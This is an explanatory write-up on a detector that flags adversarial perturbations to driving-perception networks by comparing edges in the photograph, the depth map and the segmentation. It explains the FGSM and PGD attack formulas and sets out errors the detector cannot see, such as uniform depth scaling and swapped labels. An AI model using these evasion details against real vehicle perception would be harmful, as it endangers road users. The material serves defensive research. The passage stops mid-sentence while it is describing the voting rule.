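# Detecting adversarial perturbations from disagreement between depth and segmentation

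## Depth, segmentation and the attack the detector looks for

Driving systems that rely on cameras use neural networks to work out what is in each image and how far away it is. Small changes to an image, computed to mislead these networks and hard for a person to see, can make their predictions badly wrong. One proposed way to detect these changes is to have a network predict both depth and semantic segmentation from the same image, then check whether the two predictions are consistent.

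In a street photograph taken from a moving car, another car some way ahead has an outline where its paintwork stops and the road or the buildings begin. A depth map gives the distance of every pixel from the camera, and this distance jumps at nearly the same place because the car is closer than whatever is behind it. A semantic segmentation assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or person, and its labels also change along that line. Most of the car's outline should therefore appear in the photograph, the depth map and the segmentation. The match is loose because depth barely changes where the tyres touch the road, and a shadow creates an edge in the photograph that neither prediction should contain.

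Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, attacked a scene of this kind from KITTI, a dataset recorded with car-mounted cameras. They wanted the network to predict a depth map without the car ahead but otherwise unchanged. They made this target map by cutting the car out of the original prediction and filling the hole by interpolating from the depths around its contour, then adjusted the image until the network's prediction came close to the target. The adjusted photograph looks the same as the original, but the road in its depth map looks clear. Their networks predicted only depth, so the experiment doesn't show what a segmentation of the adjusted photograph would have contained. If it still contained a car, the two predictions would contradict each other along the car's outline, which a program could detect.

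Segmentation is no more robust. In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) altered an image from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities in and around Germany. They changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, and the resulting segmentation was drastically different. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) describes a perturbation that an attacker can compute once and add to any image. On a network other than the one it was made for, it cut the overlap between predicted and correct labels on Cityscapes from 75.8% to 8.8%.

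### One encoder, two decoders

A multi-task network makes several predictions from the same image, usually with a shared encoder and one decoder per task. The encoder reduces the image to arrays of features, and each decoder builds a full-size prediction from them. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) add a detector to such a network that compares edges in the image, the depth prediction and the segmentation. Their encoder is a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, and their two decoders have the same design, with ten convolutional layers each. One pass through the network yields both predictions, which saves computing time, but anything an attacker does to the encoder's features reaches both decoders. For this reason, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial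 Attacks*, suspect that separate encoders may be safer, and they use one model per task.

For each pixel, the segmentation decoder outputs one probability per class, and these sum to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the pixel's label. The Cityscapes benchmark uses 19 classes for evaluation, including road, car and person.

The depth decoder outputs one distance per pixel. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014) points out that estimating distance from a single camera image (monocular depth estimation) is ambiguous, because infinitely many scenes could have produced the same image. Networks rely on cues such as perspective and the usual size of objects, but overall scale remains the hardest part to estimate. An edge check can tolerate errors of scale, since doubling every distance leaves the jumps in depth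 where they were. However, Wong and colleagues could also make a whole scene appear 10% closer. This attack moves no outlines in the depth map, so comparing outlines would reveal little, even though misjudging every distance by a tenth is dangerous for a car.

Researchers score a segmentation by intersection over union. For one class, say car, they count the pixels that the network rightly labelled car (true positives, TP), wrongly labelled car (false positives, FP) and failed to label car (false negatives, FN), and compute

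IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Suppose 1,000 pixels really show cars, and the network labels 900 pixels as car, 800 of them correctly. Then IoU is 800 / (800 + 100 + 200), or 73%. The mean over all classes is the mIoU. For depth, a common accuracy measure is the share of pixels whose predicted distance d and true distance d* satisfy

max(d/d*, d*/d) < 1.25

For a car 20 m away, a depth estimate counts as correct if it is between 16 m and 25 m. On 200 unperturbed KITTI images, Klingner and colleagues' network reaches an mIoU of 51.6% and a depth accuracy of 89.4%.

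Both scores count pixels, so a very dangerous attack can leave the average nearly unchanged. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) warn that IoU favours objects that fill a large part of the image, and they compute it from pixel counts pooled over the whole test set. If the car ahead covers 2% of the depth map, an attack that removes it can lower depth accuracy on that image by at most 2 percentage points.

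### What the attacker changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change r to an image x, computed to make a network produce a wrong output when it receives x + r. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and so can calculate how changing any pixel would affect the output.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why tiny changes to an input matter. If a linear unit reads n input values with weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the unit's activation by ε·m·n. This increase can be large even when ε is tiny, because n can be huge. A colour image of 192 by 640 pixels, for example, has 368,640 values. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero on the unit, because it pushes some values up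 and others down. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

The symbol ε also stands for perturbation strength, the size of the change to the image, which the studies measure in different ways and in different units.

| Study | What the figure measures | Figure given | In grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
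| Wong and colleagues | largest change to any value | up to 0.02 | about 5, if values run from 0 to 1 |
| Bär and colleagues | largest change to any value | 8 | 8 |
| Chen and colleagues | a bound on an unspecified norm, probably the largest change | 16/255 | 16 |
| Klingner and colleagues | root mean square of the changes | 1 to 32 | 1 to 32 |

Klingner and colleagues define images and perturbations on a scale from 0 to 1. A strength of 32 is impossible on that scale, so the strengths they report must be in grey levels. The root mean square they use can never exceed the largest single change in a perturbation, and it is smaller whenever some values change less than others.

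Two methods for computing r recur throughout this literature. Both use a loss J, the quantity that training makes small and the attacker makes large. It depends on the weights θ, the image x and the correct answer y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, is

r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The attack determines whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, then shifts every value by ε in its loss-increasing direction in a single step. Bär and colleagues note that an attacker who lacks the correct answer can use the network's own prediction instead.

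Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Each round takes a small step of size α from the current image xₜ, and the projection Π then brings any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. Chen and colleagues run 40 rounds. The Cityscapes attack by Bär and colleagues is similar, with steps of one grey level and ten rounds, a number set by their rule. However, it moves down the gradient, towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

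PGD's reputation as the strong standard attack rests on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it ended at nearly the same loss every time. From this they conjecture that no other method using only gradients will do much better. The images were small and came from classification benchmarks, so they were very different from street scenes. PGD is also a limited test of a detector when its loss covers only depth and segmentation, because it is strong at raising the loss the attacker gives it, and that loss doesn't reward evading detection.

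FGSM and PGD, as used in these studies, alter the whole image slightly. A printed patch alters only a small region, but by as much as the attacker likes, and the camera photographs it as part of the scene. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, similarly divides attacks into digital ones that change pixel values and physical ones that change road signs or lighting. Depth networks are also vulnerable to physical attacks. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) cites patches fixed to a vehicle that caused mean depth errors above 6 m in real driving video. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used projected light to make parts of objects disappear from the estimated scene. A patch attack does not always require white-box access. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo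 Depth Estimation* (2025) considers an attacker who targets two-camera depth estimation with a patch designed on a substitute network.

Whole-image attacks are harder to carry out on a real car, because the attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the network. Wong and colleagues needed about 12 seconds to compute the perturbation for each frame and concluded that their perturbations could do no harm outside the laboratory. That is too reassuring as a general rule, because a universal perturbation only has to be computed once. Patches still look like the more practical threat, but the main results on consistency detectors concern whole-image changes. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that their detector might do worse on local perturbations. Chen and colleagues designed theirs partly to handle such perturbations, but their main experiments also use whole-image PGD, and they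 tested a physical patch on traffic signs separately.

### What an alarm is worth

This kind of detector computes a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. It does not put the missing car back into the depth map, and the alarm alone does not identify which prediction is wrong. Klingner and colleagues intend the alarm as a warning to the planning system, which must then decide whether to slow down, rely on other sensors or hand over control.

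The detection rate is the share of perturbed images that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that do. Moving the threshold changes both. Klingner and colleagues tested FGSM at strength 4 on their 200 KITTI images, and their published rates correspond to these counts:

| False-alarm rate | Clean, alarm | Clean, no alarm | Perturbed, alarm | Perturbed, no alarm | Detection rate |
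|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 190 | 84 | 116 | 42% |
| 20% | 40 | 160 | about 180 | about 20 | about 90% |

Against the same attack, the same detector misses either more than half of the perturbed images or about a tenth of them, depending on how many false alarms its owner will accept. Klingner and colleagues choose a false alarm rate of 5% because more would be impractical, but even 5% is a lot. Their system processes 20 images a second, so on an ordinary drive it would raise an average of one false alarm per second (probably in bursts, since neighbouring frames look alike). The table also contains as many perturbed images as clean ones, which would not happen on a real road. If one frame in a thousand were perturbed, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine at the 5% setting.

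Chen and colleagues instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen perturbed image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but most of the area lies at false-alarm rates that nobody would accept in a car. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUC and still have a poor detection rate at 5% false alarms.

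All of these measures bear on the claim that perturbed images get lower consistency scores than clean ones. A second claim about consistency detectors is that the scores fall because the tasks disagree, but good detection rates do not establish this. A perturbation adds fine texture to the photograph, and a score that compares edges in the photograph with edges in the predictions can drop for that reason alone, even while depth and segmentation agree. The cause of the drop matters most for a selective attack, a perturbation computed to damage one task while keeping the others accurate. If disagreement between tasks lowers the score, an attack that erases the car from the depth map but leaves it in the segmentation should be easy to catch. If added texture lowers it, detection depends on how heavily the attacker has altered the photograph, and a small enough perturbation could erase the car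 from the depth map undetected.

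## Computing how well the image, depth map and segmentation agree

The formulas behind the score determine whether it falls because the tasks disagree or because texture was added. Klingner and colleagues turn the photograph, the depth map and the segmentation into edge maps, which record how sharply values change between neighbouring pixels, and then compare these maps in pairs. The calculation uses only subtraction, averaging and one similarity formula, so a row of eight pixels is enough to work out which errors change the score.

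### Three edge maps

Each edge map has two layers. The ∂h (height) layer holds the difference between each pixel and its vertical neighbour, and the ∂w (width) layer holds the difference between each pixel and its horizontal neighbour. For example, the roof line of a car appears in the ∂h layer and its sides in the ∂w layer.

In the photograph, pixel i has a red, a green and a blue value (R, G and B), each between 0 and 1. Its edge strength is the absolute difference averaged over the three colours:

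image edge at i = ( (|∂h Rᵢ| + |∂h Gᵢ| + |∂h Bᵢ|) / 3 , (|∂w Rᵢ| + |∂w Gᵢ| + |∂w Bᵢ|) / 3 )

If a car's paint has the value 0.2 in every colour channel and the building behind it has 0.5, the edge strength at the car's side is 0.3. The same formula applies to shadow borders, lane markings and the grain of the asphalt.

For the depth map, Klingner and colleagues first take the inverse of each distance and divide it by the average inverse over the whole image:

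ηᵢ = 1 / dᵢ

η̃ᵢ = ηᵢ / mean(η)

depth edge at i = ( |∂h η̃ᵢ| , |∂w η̃ᵢ| )

Here dᵢ is the predicted depth at pixel i, ηᵢ is its inverse, and η̃ᵢ is the mean-normalised inverse depth, which averages 1 over the image. Inverting the depth gives nearby objects more weight. A step from 10 m to 20 m changes 1/d by 0.05, while a step from 50 m to 60 m changes it by only 0.0033. *The Edge of Depth* (Zhu, Brazil and Liu, 2020) also takes its depth edges from an inverse quantity, so that the borders of close objects stand out. This weighting suits driving, where close objects are more urgent, but a distant pedestrian contributes very little to the score.

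The division by the mean comes from how depth networks are trained. Networks that learn depth from unlabelled video usually have a smoothness loss, which penalises changes in inverse depth. *Unsupervised Learning of Depth, Optical Flow and Pose with Occlusion* (2020) explains that normalising makes this loss less sensitive to absolute scale. Otherwise a network could reduce the penalty just by shrinking all its inverse depths. Recent work still normalises this way, for instance *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation* (2026). Klingner and colleagues do so because earlier loss functions usually did, so their detector is also insensitive to scale, a property that made sense for training.

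The segmentation gives each pixel a class number mᵢ, and an edge is simply a place where two neighbours have different classes:

segmentation edge at i = ( [∂h mᵢ ≠ 0] , [∂w mᵢ ≠ 0] )

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them is true and 0 if it is false. The result therefore doesn't depend on how the classes are numbered, and a boundary between road and pavement is exactly as strong as one between road and pedestrian.

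### SSIM and the three pairs

To compare two edge maps, Klingner and colleagues use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which began as a measure of picture quality. It looks at the same small window in both maps and computes

SSIM = [ (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) · (2σ₁₂ + C₂) ] / [ (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) · (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂) ]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is positive when high values tend to fall in the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives their usual values as C₁ = (0.01·L)² and C₂ = (0.03·L)², where L is the range of the values. It gives the usual window as 11 by 11 pixels, with weights that decrease with distance from the centre. The window moves across the whole image, and the final score is the average over all positions. As *DSSIM* (2022) notes, the score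 reaches 1 only if the two inputs are identical, and with non-negative values it falls below 0 only where the covariance is negative.

Anyone reproducing the detector has to fix these settings, because software packages differ. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares common implementations that make different design choices, and *Image Thresholding* (2026) gives 7 as the default window size in scikit-image, a widely used Python library. Klingner and colleagues refer to the original formulation for their detector, although their training loss, which rewards matching edges, uses 3 by 3 patches. The reference still leaves some doubt about L, because image and segmentation edges lie between 0 and 1 but normalised depth edges have no fixed upper limit. The calculations below use L = 1 wherever the constants matter.

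Three edge maps make three pairs. The averages here are for Klingner and colleagues' full model on their 200 unperturbed KITTI images:

| Pair | What it compares | Clean average |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation–image | one output with the photograph | 0.21 |
| Image–depth | one output with the photograph | 0.36 |
| Segmentation–depth | two outputs with each other | 0.44 |

Only the segmentation–depth score measures cross-task consistency. The other two scores each compare one output with the photograph, so an attacker who adds texture to the photograph changes both, even if neither output changes. The detector raises an alarm when at least two scores are too low, so it can raise one even when depth and segmentation agree.

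### One row of pixels

If the left half of a row shows a car 10 m away and the right half shows a building 20 m away, the average inverse depth is 0.075. The normalised values are then 0.1/0.075 = 1.33 for the car and 0.05/0.075 = 0.67 for the building. The last pixel has no neighbour to its right, so its edge value is 0.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
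| Colour value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Image edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depth (m) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Normalised inverse depth | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Depth edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class | car | car | car | car | building | building | building | building |
| Segmentation edge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

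To isolate the effect of position, compare two binary rows, each with a single edge of height 1. Treat the row as one SSIM window with equal weights and ignore the constants. Each row has a mean of 1/8 and a variance of 7/64. If the two edges are at the same pixel, the covariance is also 7/64 and the score is 1. If one edge moves by a single pixel, the covariance becomes −1/64, and the score is

2 · (−1/64) / (2 · 7/64) = −1/7 ≈ −0.14

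Moving the edge by three pixels instead of one gives the same −0.14, so in this example a smaller displacement does not improve the score. The weighted 11 by 11 window gives a lower score for a one-pixel displacement, about −0.3 for a long vertical boundary when the window is centred on one of the two lines.

Position is not everything, though. When two windows contain the same pattern of edges but one pattern is r times as strong as the other, the score without constants is

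( 2r / (1 + r²) )²

The three edges in the table line up perfectly but have different heights: 0.3, 0.67 and 1. The segmentation–image pair scores 0.30, the image–depth pair 0.56 and the segmentation–depth pair 0.85. The clean KITTI averages follow the same order, so some of the gap between those averages and 1 may come from differences in edge strength rather than misplaced boundaries.

Blur lowers the segmentation–depth score even more. If the depth network blurs the car's side so that pixel 5 has a depth of 13.3 m, the single depth edge of 0.67 becomes two neighbouring edges of 0.32. The score then drops from 0.85 to 0.42, although the predicted depth is wrong at only one pixel.

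Most of an edge map is empty, so windows without any boundary matter a great deal. If both windows contain only zeros, the constants cancel and the score is 1. But SSIM is extremely sensitive to small differences near zero. *Understanding SSIM* compares a black image with one of uniform brightness 26 out of 255 and gets a score of almost 0.

A perfectly even patch of road with no class boundary in it has a segmentation–image score of 1. An FGSM perturbation of strength 4 moves every colour value up or down by 4 grey levels. If the directions are random and independent, neighbouring values then differ by 4 grey levels on average, and the patch's score falls to about 0.26, even though the segmentation is unchanged and still correct. Real asphalt already has some texture, so the score would fall less on a real road, but the example shows that added texture alone can lower a consistency score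 a lot.

### Two errors that leave the edges unchanged

A wrong scale is invisible in the depth edges. If a perturbation multiplies every predicted depth by the same factor k, every inverse depth becomes η/k and their mean becomes mean(η)/k. The factor cancels:

(ηᵢ/k) / (mean(η)/k) = ηᵢ / mean(η) = η̃ᵢ

In the example row, depths of 13 m and 26 m give the same normalised values as 10 m and 20 m, so the segmentation–depth score cannot change unless the segmentation does.

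Wong and colleagues showed that an attacker can get very close to this case. Besides the 10% shift already described, they scaled the predicted depth of whole street scenes by up to 30% in either direction with little error. A car 20 m ahead could appear 26 m ahead. At 50 km/h, the extra 6 m would make the planning system overestimate the time available for braking by a little over 0.4 seconds. Measuring depth accuracy may not reveal this kind of error, since a scene that is uniformly 10% too far away can still get a nearly perfect score.

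The image–output scores may fall during such an attack because the perturbation changes the photograph, but an alarm raised for that reason would not show that the distances are wrong. To check scale, a detector needs information from outside the three edge maps, such as a radar reading or the camera's known height above the road. It could also compare the mean inverse depth with that of the previous frame, but this would catch only a sudden change.

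The factor cancels only if it is the same for the whole scene. Adding 5 m to every depth in the row lowers the depth edge from 0.67 to 0.5, and moving only the car changes it too. A wrong depth map can agree better with the segmentation than the correct one. If an attacker changes the car's depth from 10 m to 9 m and leaves the building's unchanged, the depth edge grows to 0.76, closer to the height of the segmentation edge, and the segmentation–depth score rises from 0.85 to 0.93.

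The absolute value in the formula also removes information about which side of an edge is nearer. A depth map that puts the car at 20 m and the building at 10 m has the same edges as the correct one.

For the segmentation, the equivalent error is an exchange of labels, because the formula uses only whether two neighbours have different classes. If a perturbation turns every road pixel into pavement and every pavement pixel into road, every segmentation edge keeps its value of 1. More generally, a region can take any class that none of its neighbours has without changing any edges. A pedestrian standing in front of a road and a building can become a pole, but cannot become road, because the boundary along the legs would disappear.

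Such errors can be serious even when the depth map is right. If a pedestrian is labelled as a pole, the planner still receives an obstacle at the correct distance, but the label gives no indication that it might step into the road. If the road and pavement labels are swapped, the planner could plan a route along the pavement. Intersection over union (IoU) would reveal the swap, because it would drop to 0 for both classes, but computing it requires the correct labels, which a car on the road does not have.

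### Correct scenes with low scores

The edge rule also fails in the other direction. In many ordinary scenes an edge is missing from one of the three maps, or present in only one, and all the predictions are correct:

| Scene | Photograph | Depth | Segmentation | Scores that suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow or lane marking on the road | edge | no edge | no edge | segmentation–image, image–depth |
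| Kerb between road and pavement | edge | almost no edge | edge | image–depth, segmentation–depth |
| One car partly hiding another | edge | edge | no edge | segmentation–image, segmentation–depth |
| Dark car against a dark hedge | almost no edge | edge | edge | segmentation–image, image–depth |

Two cars belong to the same class, so the segmentation has no boundary between them even if one is 10 m away and the other 30 m. At a kerb, depth hardly jumps because the surface continues from the road up to the pavement. Klingner and colleagues mention shadows and textures when they concede that pushing the network towards matching edges may not be best for its accuracy.

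Each of these scenes lowers two scores, because the map that differs from the others belongs to two of the three pairs. Requiring two low scores before raising the alarm therefore doesn't prevent false alarms on these scenes. They usually don't cause one anyway, because the mismatch covers a small part of the image and the clean images used to set the threshold also contain shadows and kerbs.

Even an empty road produces mismatches. On flat ground, inverse depth falls at a steady rate from each image row to the one above it. If the stretch between 10 m and 20 m ahead fills 30 rows, inverse depth changes by 0.05 over those rows. With the mean of 0.075 from the example, the normalised change is about 0.02 per row. The ∂h layer of the depth edges has this small value all over the road, where the segmentation edges are 0. The SSIM of such a window is about 0.17, even though both outputs are exactly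 right.

Depth and segmentation share only some of their borders, as Zhu and colleagues observed when they tried to use the borders of one to improve the other. They sorted the classes into foreground (objects, vehicles and people) and background (everything else) and kept only the boundaries between these two groups. This removes the kerb from the segmentation edges, but it doesn't add the missing boundary between two overlapping cars, and it deletes the boundary between a car and a person standing in front of it.

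They also measured agreement in pixels. For each point on a segmentation edge, they found the distance to the nearest depth edge, up to a limit of 20 pixels. The average was about 3 pixels. A boundary displaced by one pixel gives a distance of one pixel, whereas its SSIM drops below zero. This tolerance of small shifts would be useful because depth predictions are least accurate near boundaries. In their own model, 71% of depths within 3 pixels of an edge were accurate, compared with 90% over the whole image.

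To work in a detector, however, their measure would also have to count the segmentation edge points that have no depth edge within the limit. It leaves these points out, which is sensible when the aim is to move depth edges into place. But if an attack erased a car completely from the depth map, much of the car's outline could drop out of the average, and the measure would miss the disagreement.

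### Whole images and patches

Klingner and colleagues average SSIM over the entire image. The smaller an attacked object is, the less it can move that average.

Their KITTI images are 192 pixels high and 640 wide, or 122,880 pixels. A car of 50 by 50 pixels covers 2% of this area. If an attacker erases the car from the depth map, the segmentation–depth comparison changes mainly in windows that touch the car's outline. The centres of these 11-by-11-pixel windows form a band 10 pixels wide, which contains 60² − 40² = 2,000 pixels. Even if the score at every one of these pixels fell from 1 to 0, the average for the whole image would drop by only 2,000/122,880, or 0.016. The clean average is 0.44, and it probably varies by more than 0.016 between a narrow street and an open road.

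Erasing the car also changes the mean inverse depth, which rescales the depth edges in the rest of the image. This effect is small too. If the car was at 10 m and the attacker replaces it with a surface at 20 m, a mean inverse depth of 0.075 falls by 0.001, and the other depth edges become about 1.4% stronger.

Klingner and colleagues suggest applying the detector to patches of the image to deal with local perturbations. This doesn't require a new similarity measure, because SSIM already produces a map of local scores before the final averaging. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* describes this map, which shows where two images differ. A patch detector can average the map over small areas and compare each average with its own threshold.

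The image divides exactly into 30 patches of 64 by 64 pixels. If the erased car lies in the middle of a patch, the affected band covers 2,000 of the patch's 4,096 pixels, and the same fall from 1 to 0 lowers the patch score by 0.49, which is 30 times the effect on the whole image's score. A car on the border between patches would spread its effect over two or four patches, so the patches should overlap. A patch alarm would also give the planning system a location, which a single score for the image cannot do.

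A patch detector should divide by the mean inverse depth of the whole image before it cuts the edge maps into patches. If it normalised each patch separately, an attacker could make everything within one patch appear 30% farther away without changing the depth edges inside that patch. The detector already cannot detect this kind of error when it affects the whole scene, and it would then miss it for single objects too.

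More scores also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of 30 patches had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the patches were independent, 79% of clean images would set off at least one. To keep the rate at 5% per image, each patch could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.17%. Klingner and colleagues' 200 clean images would give 6,000 patch scores, of which about 10 would fall below such a threshold, and those 10 might well come from a few images with unusual shadows. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the allowable rate per patch is somewhat higher. But patches of sky and kerb have very different normal scores, and setting separate thresholds for different parts of the image would leave even fewer clean examples for each threshold.

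## Training for agreement and setting the alarm threshold

A detector based on these scores flags an image as suspicious when its score falls below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how well the three edge maps agree on unaltered images. Klingner and colleagues train their network to raise this agreement, then set the threshold near the bottom of the range of scores these images receive.

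### Matching edges to improve depth

Training for agreement began as a way to get better depth maps. Zhu and colleagues found that a segmentation network trained on only 200 labelled KITTI images placed object borders more accurately than any image-based depth network. They therefore used the segmentation to correct the depth map, but not the reverse.

Zhu and colleagues' measure, the distance from each segmentation edge point to the nearest depth edge, cannot serve directly as a training loss because a pixel counts as an edge only if the change there exceeds a cut-off, and this yes-or-no test provides no gradient. Instead, they bent a copy of the predicted depth map so that its edges moved onto the segmentation's edges. The bending fades out within about 7 pixels. Training then penalises the difference between the network's depth map and the bent copy. Repeating this at every step gradually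 moves the depth edges towards the segmentation edges.

Other researchers used segmentation to improve depth estimates without comparing depth edges with segmentation edges. *Towards Scene Understanding* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trains on pairs of images from two cameras side by side and requires the segmentations of the two views to be consistent. *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Klingner, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2020) introduced SGDepth, the direct predecessor of the detector's network. SGDepth learns depth from video without distance labels. The predicted depth and the camera's estimated motion determine where each pixel should appear in the previous and next frames, and training penalises colour differences between pixels that should match. Objects that move between frames cause colour differences even when their predicted depth is right, so SGDepth uses the segmentation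 to leave cars, pedestrians and other movable objects out of the comparison. It learns their depth from frames in which they are not moving.

SGDepth does have one loss that compares edges, but it pairs depth with the photograph:

smoothness loss at i = |∂h η̃ᵢ| · exp(−|∂h xᵢ|) + |∂w η̃ᵢ| · exp(−|∂w xᵢ|)

Here η̃ is the mean-normalised inverse depth and x is the photograph. The rule penalises a jump in depth less where the colours also change, and it adds no penalty where a shadow changes the colours without a matching jump in depth.

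Learning depth may also make segmentation more robust. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (Klingner, Bar and Fingscheidt, 2020) compared joint training on depth and segmentation with training on segmentation alone, using Cityscapes. The jointly trained network segmented clean images better and was more robust to both noise and attacks.

### The edge-consistency loss

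The detector's network has a training term that rewards matching edges in all three pairs:

J_con = 1 − (1 / 6N) · Σ SSIMᵢ(edge map a, edge map b)

The sum runs over the N pixels of the image, the three pairs and the two edge directions, which is where the 6 comes from. J_con would be 0 if every pair matched perfectly. The total loss is

J = J_seg + J_depth + μ · J_con

where J_seg penalises wrong classes, J_depth penalises the colour differences between video frames, and μ is 0.003. This weight is very small. Raising every SSIM value from 0 to 1 would lower the total loss by 0.003. In J_depth, which weights plain colour differences by 0.15, an average difference of 5 grey levels out of 255 costs about the same.

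The detector's segmentation edges are either 0 or 1, so they have the same gradient problem as the distance that Zhu and colleagues measured. During training, Klingner and colleagues take the edges from the class probabilities instead:

training segmentation edge at i = ( Σₛ |∂h yᵢₛ| / S , Σₛ |∂w yᵢₛ| / S )

Here yᵢₛ is the probability of class s at pixel i, and S is the number of classes. Suppose S is 19 and the network assigns probability 1 to car at one pixel and probability 1 to building at the next. The car probability drops by 1 and the building probability rises by 1, so the edge is 2/19, or about 0.11. The detector gives the same boundary a height of 1.

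Because of this difference, one depth map can score better under the loss and another under the detector. In the earlier example row, with a car at 10 m and a building at 20 m, the depth edge was 0.67 and the detector's segmentation–depth score was 0.85. Under the loss, ignoring SSIM's constants, the same pair scores only about 0.1. If the depth edge shrank to 0.3, the height of the image edge, the loss would improve for both pairs that involve depth, but the detector's segmentation–depth score would fall to 0.30.

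The training images come from two datasets because neither provides the data for both tasks. Cityscapes has class labels for J_seg, and KITTI has about 29,000 video frames for J_depth. Each batch contains six images from each dataset, all 192 by 640 pixels. The network processes all 12, but each task's loss applies only to the images from its own dataset. The edge-consistency loss needs no labels.

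Gradients from both tasks then update the shared ResNet-18 encoder. Klingner and colleagues weight the depth gradient by 0.9 and the segmentation gradient by 0.1, following a scheme from SGDepth. They apply these weights only where the gradients enter the encoder, so each decoder still trains on its own task's full gradient. Training lasts 40 epochs, and the learning rate drops from 0.0001 to 0.00001 after the first 30.

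### What the loss changed on clean images

Klingner and colleagues trained several versions of the network and averaged each consistency score over the 200 clean KITTI images. Depth accuracy is again the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Training | Segmentation–image | Image–depth | Segmentation–depth | mIoU | Depth accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
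| Segmentation only | 0.20 | – | – | 45.2% | – |
| Depth only | – | 0.34 | – | – | 87.8% |
| Both tasks, no consistency loss | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 50.1% | 89.4% |
| Both tasks, smoothness loss | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 47.4% | 89.3% |
| SGDepth | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 50.1% | 89.8% |
| Consistency loss on segmentation–image only | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 48.8% | 89.4% |
| Consistency loss on image–depth only | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 51.1% | 88.5% |
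| Consistency loss on segmentation–depth only | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 48.5% | 89.1% |
| Consistency loss on all three pairs | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 51.6% | 89.4% |

Applying the loss to all three pairs raises the scores from 0.20, 0.34 and 0.41 to 0.21, 0.36 and 0.44. It also raises mIoU by 1.5 percentage points and leaves depth accuracy unchanged. Learning two tasks instead of one improves accuracy more, raising mIoU by 4.9 points and depth accuracy by 1.6 points.

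These gains in agreement are small, and the largest is hard to attribute to the consistency loss. SGDepth also reaches 0.44 for segmentation–depth without any consistency loss, and training with the ordinary smoothness loss gives 0.43. The table has only one value per model, so some of the differences could be no larger than the variation between two training runs of the same network.

Klingner and colleagues report that raising one pair's score usually lowered another's when they applied the loss to a single pair with a larger weight of 0.01. Training on image–depth raised that pair's score from 0.34 to 0.52 but lowered the segmentation–depth score from 0.41 to 0.24. A photograph is full of shadows, lane markings and texture, and a depth map that copies them matches the photograph better and the segmentation worse. Depth edges may also have shrunk towards the contrast of the photograph,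 as in the example row. The other two single-pair runs give this claim little support. Training on segmentation–depth lowered the image–depth score by only 0.01, and training on segmentation–image lowered no score but didn't raise its own.

The loss is meant to increase agreement on clean images so that a perturbation has more agreement to disturb. Detection did improve with the loss, but the averages in the table did not guarantee that. The threshold is set among the lowest clean scores, so those scores need to rise, not just the average. If the average rose by 0.02 but the scores also became more spread out, the threshold might have to go down.

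### Three thresholds and a vote

For each pair, Klingner and colleagues collect the scores of clean validation images and choose a threshold θ so that a fraction γ of the scores lies below it. With 200 images and a γ of 5%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh lowest scores. Each pair needs its own threshold because the clean averages range from 0.21 to 0.44. A new image then gets one vote per pair:

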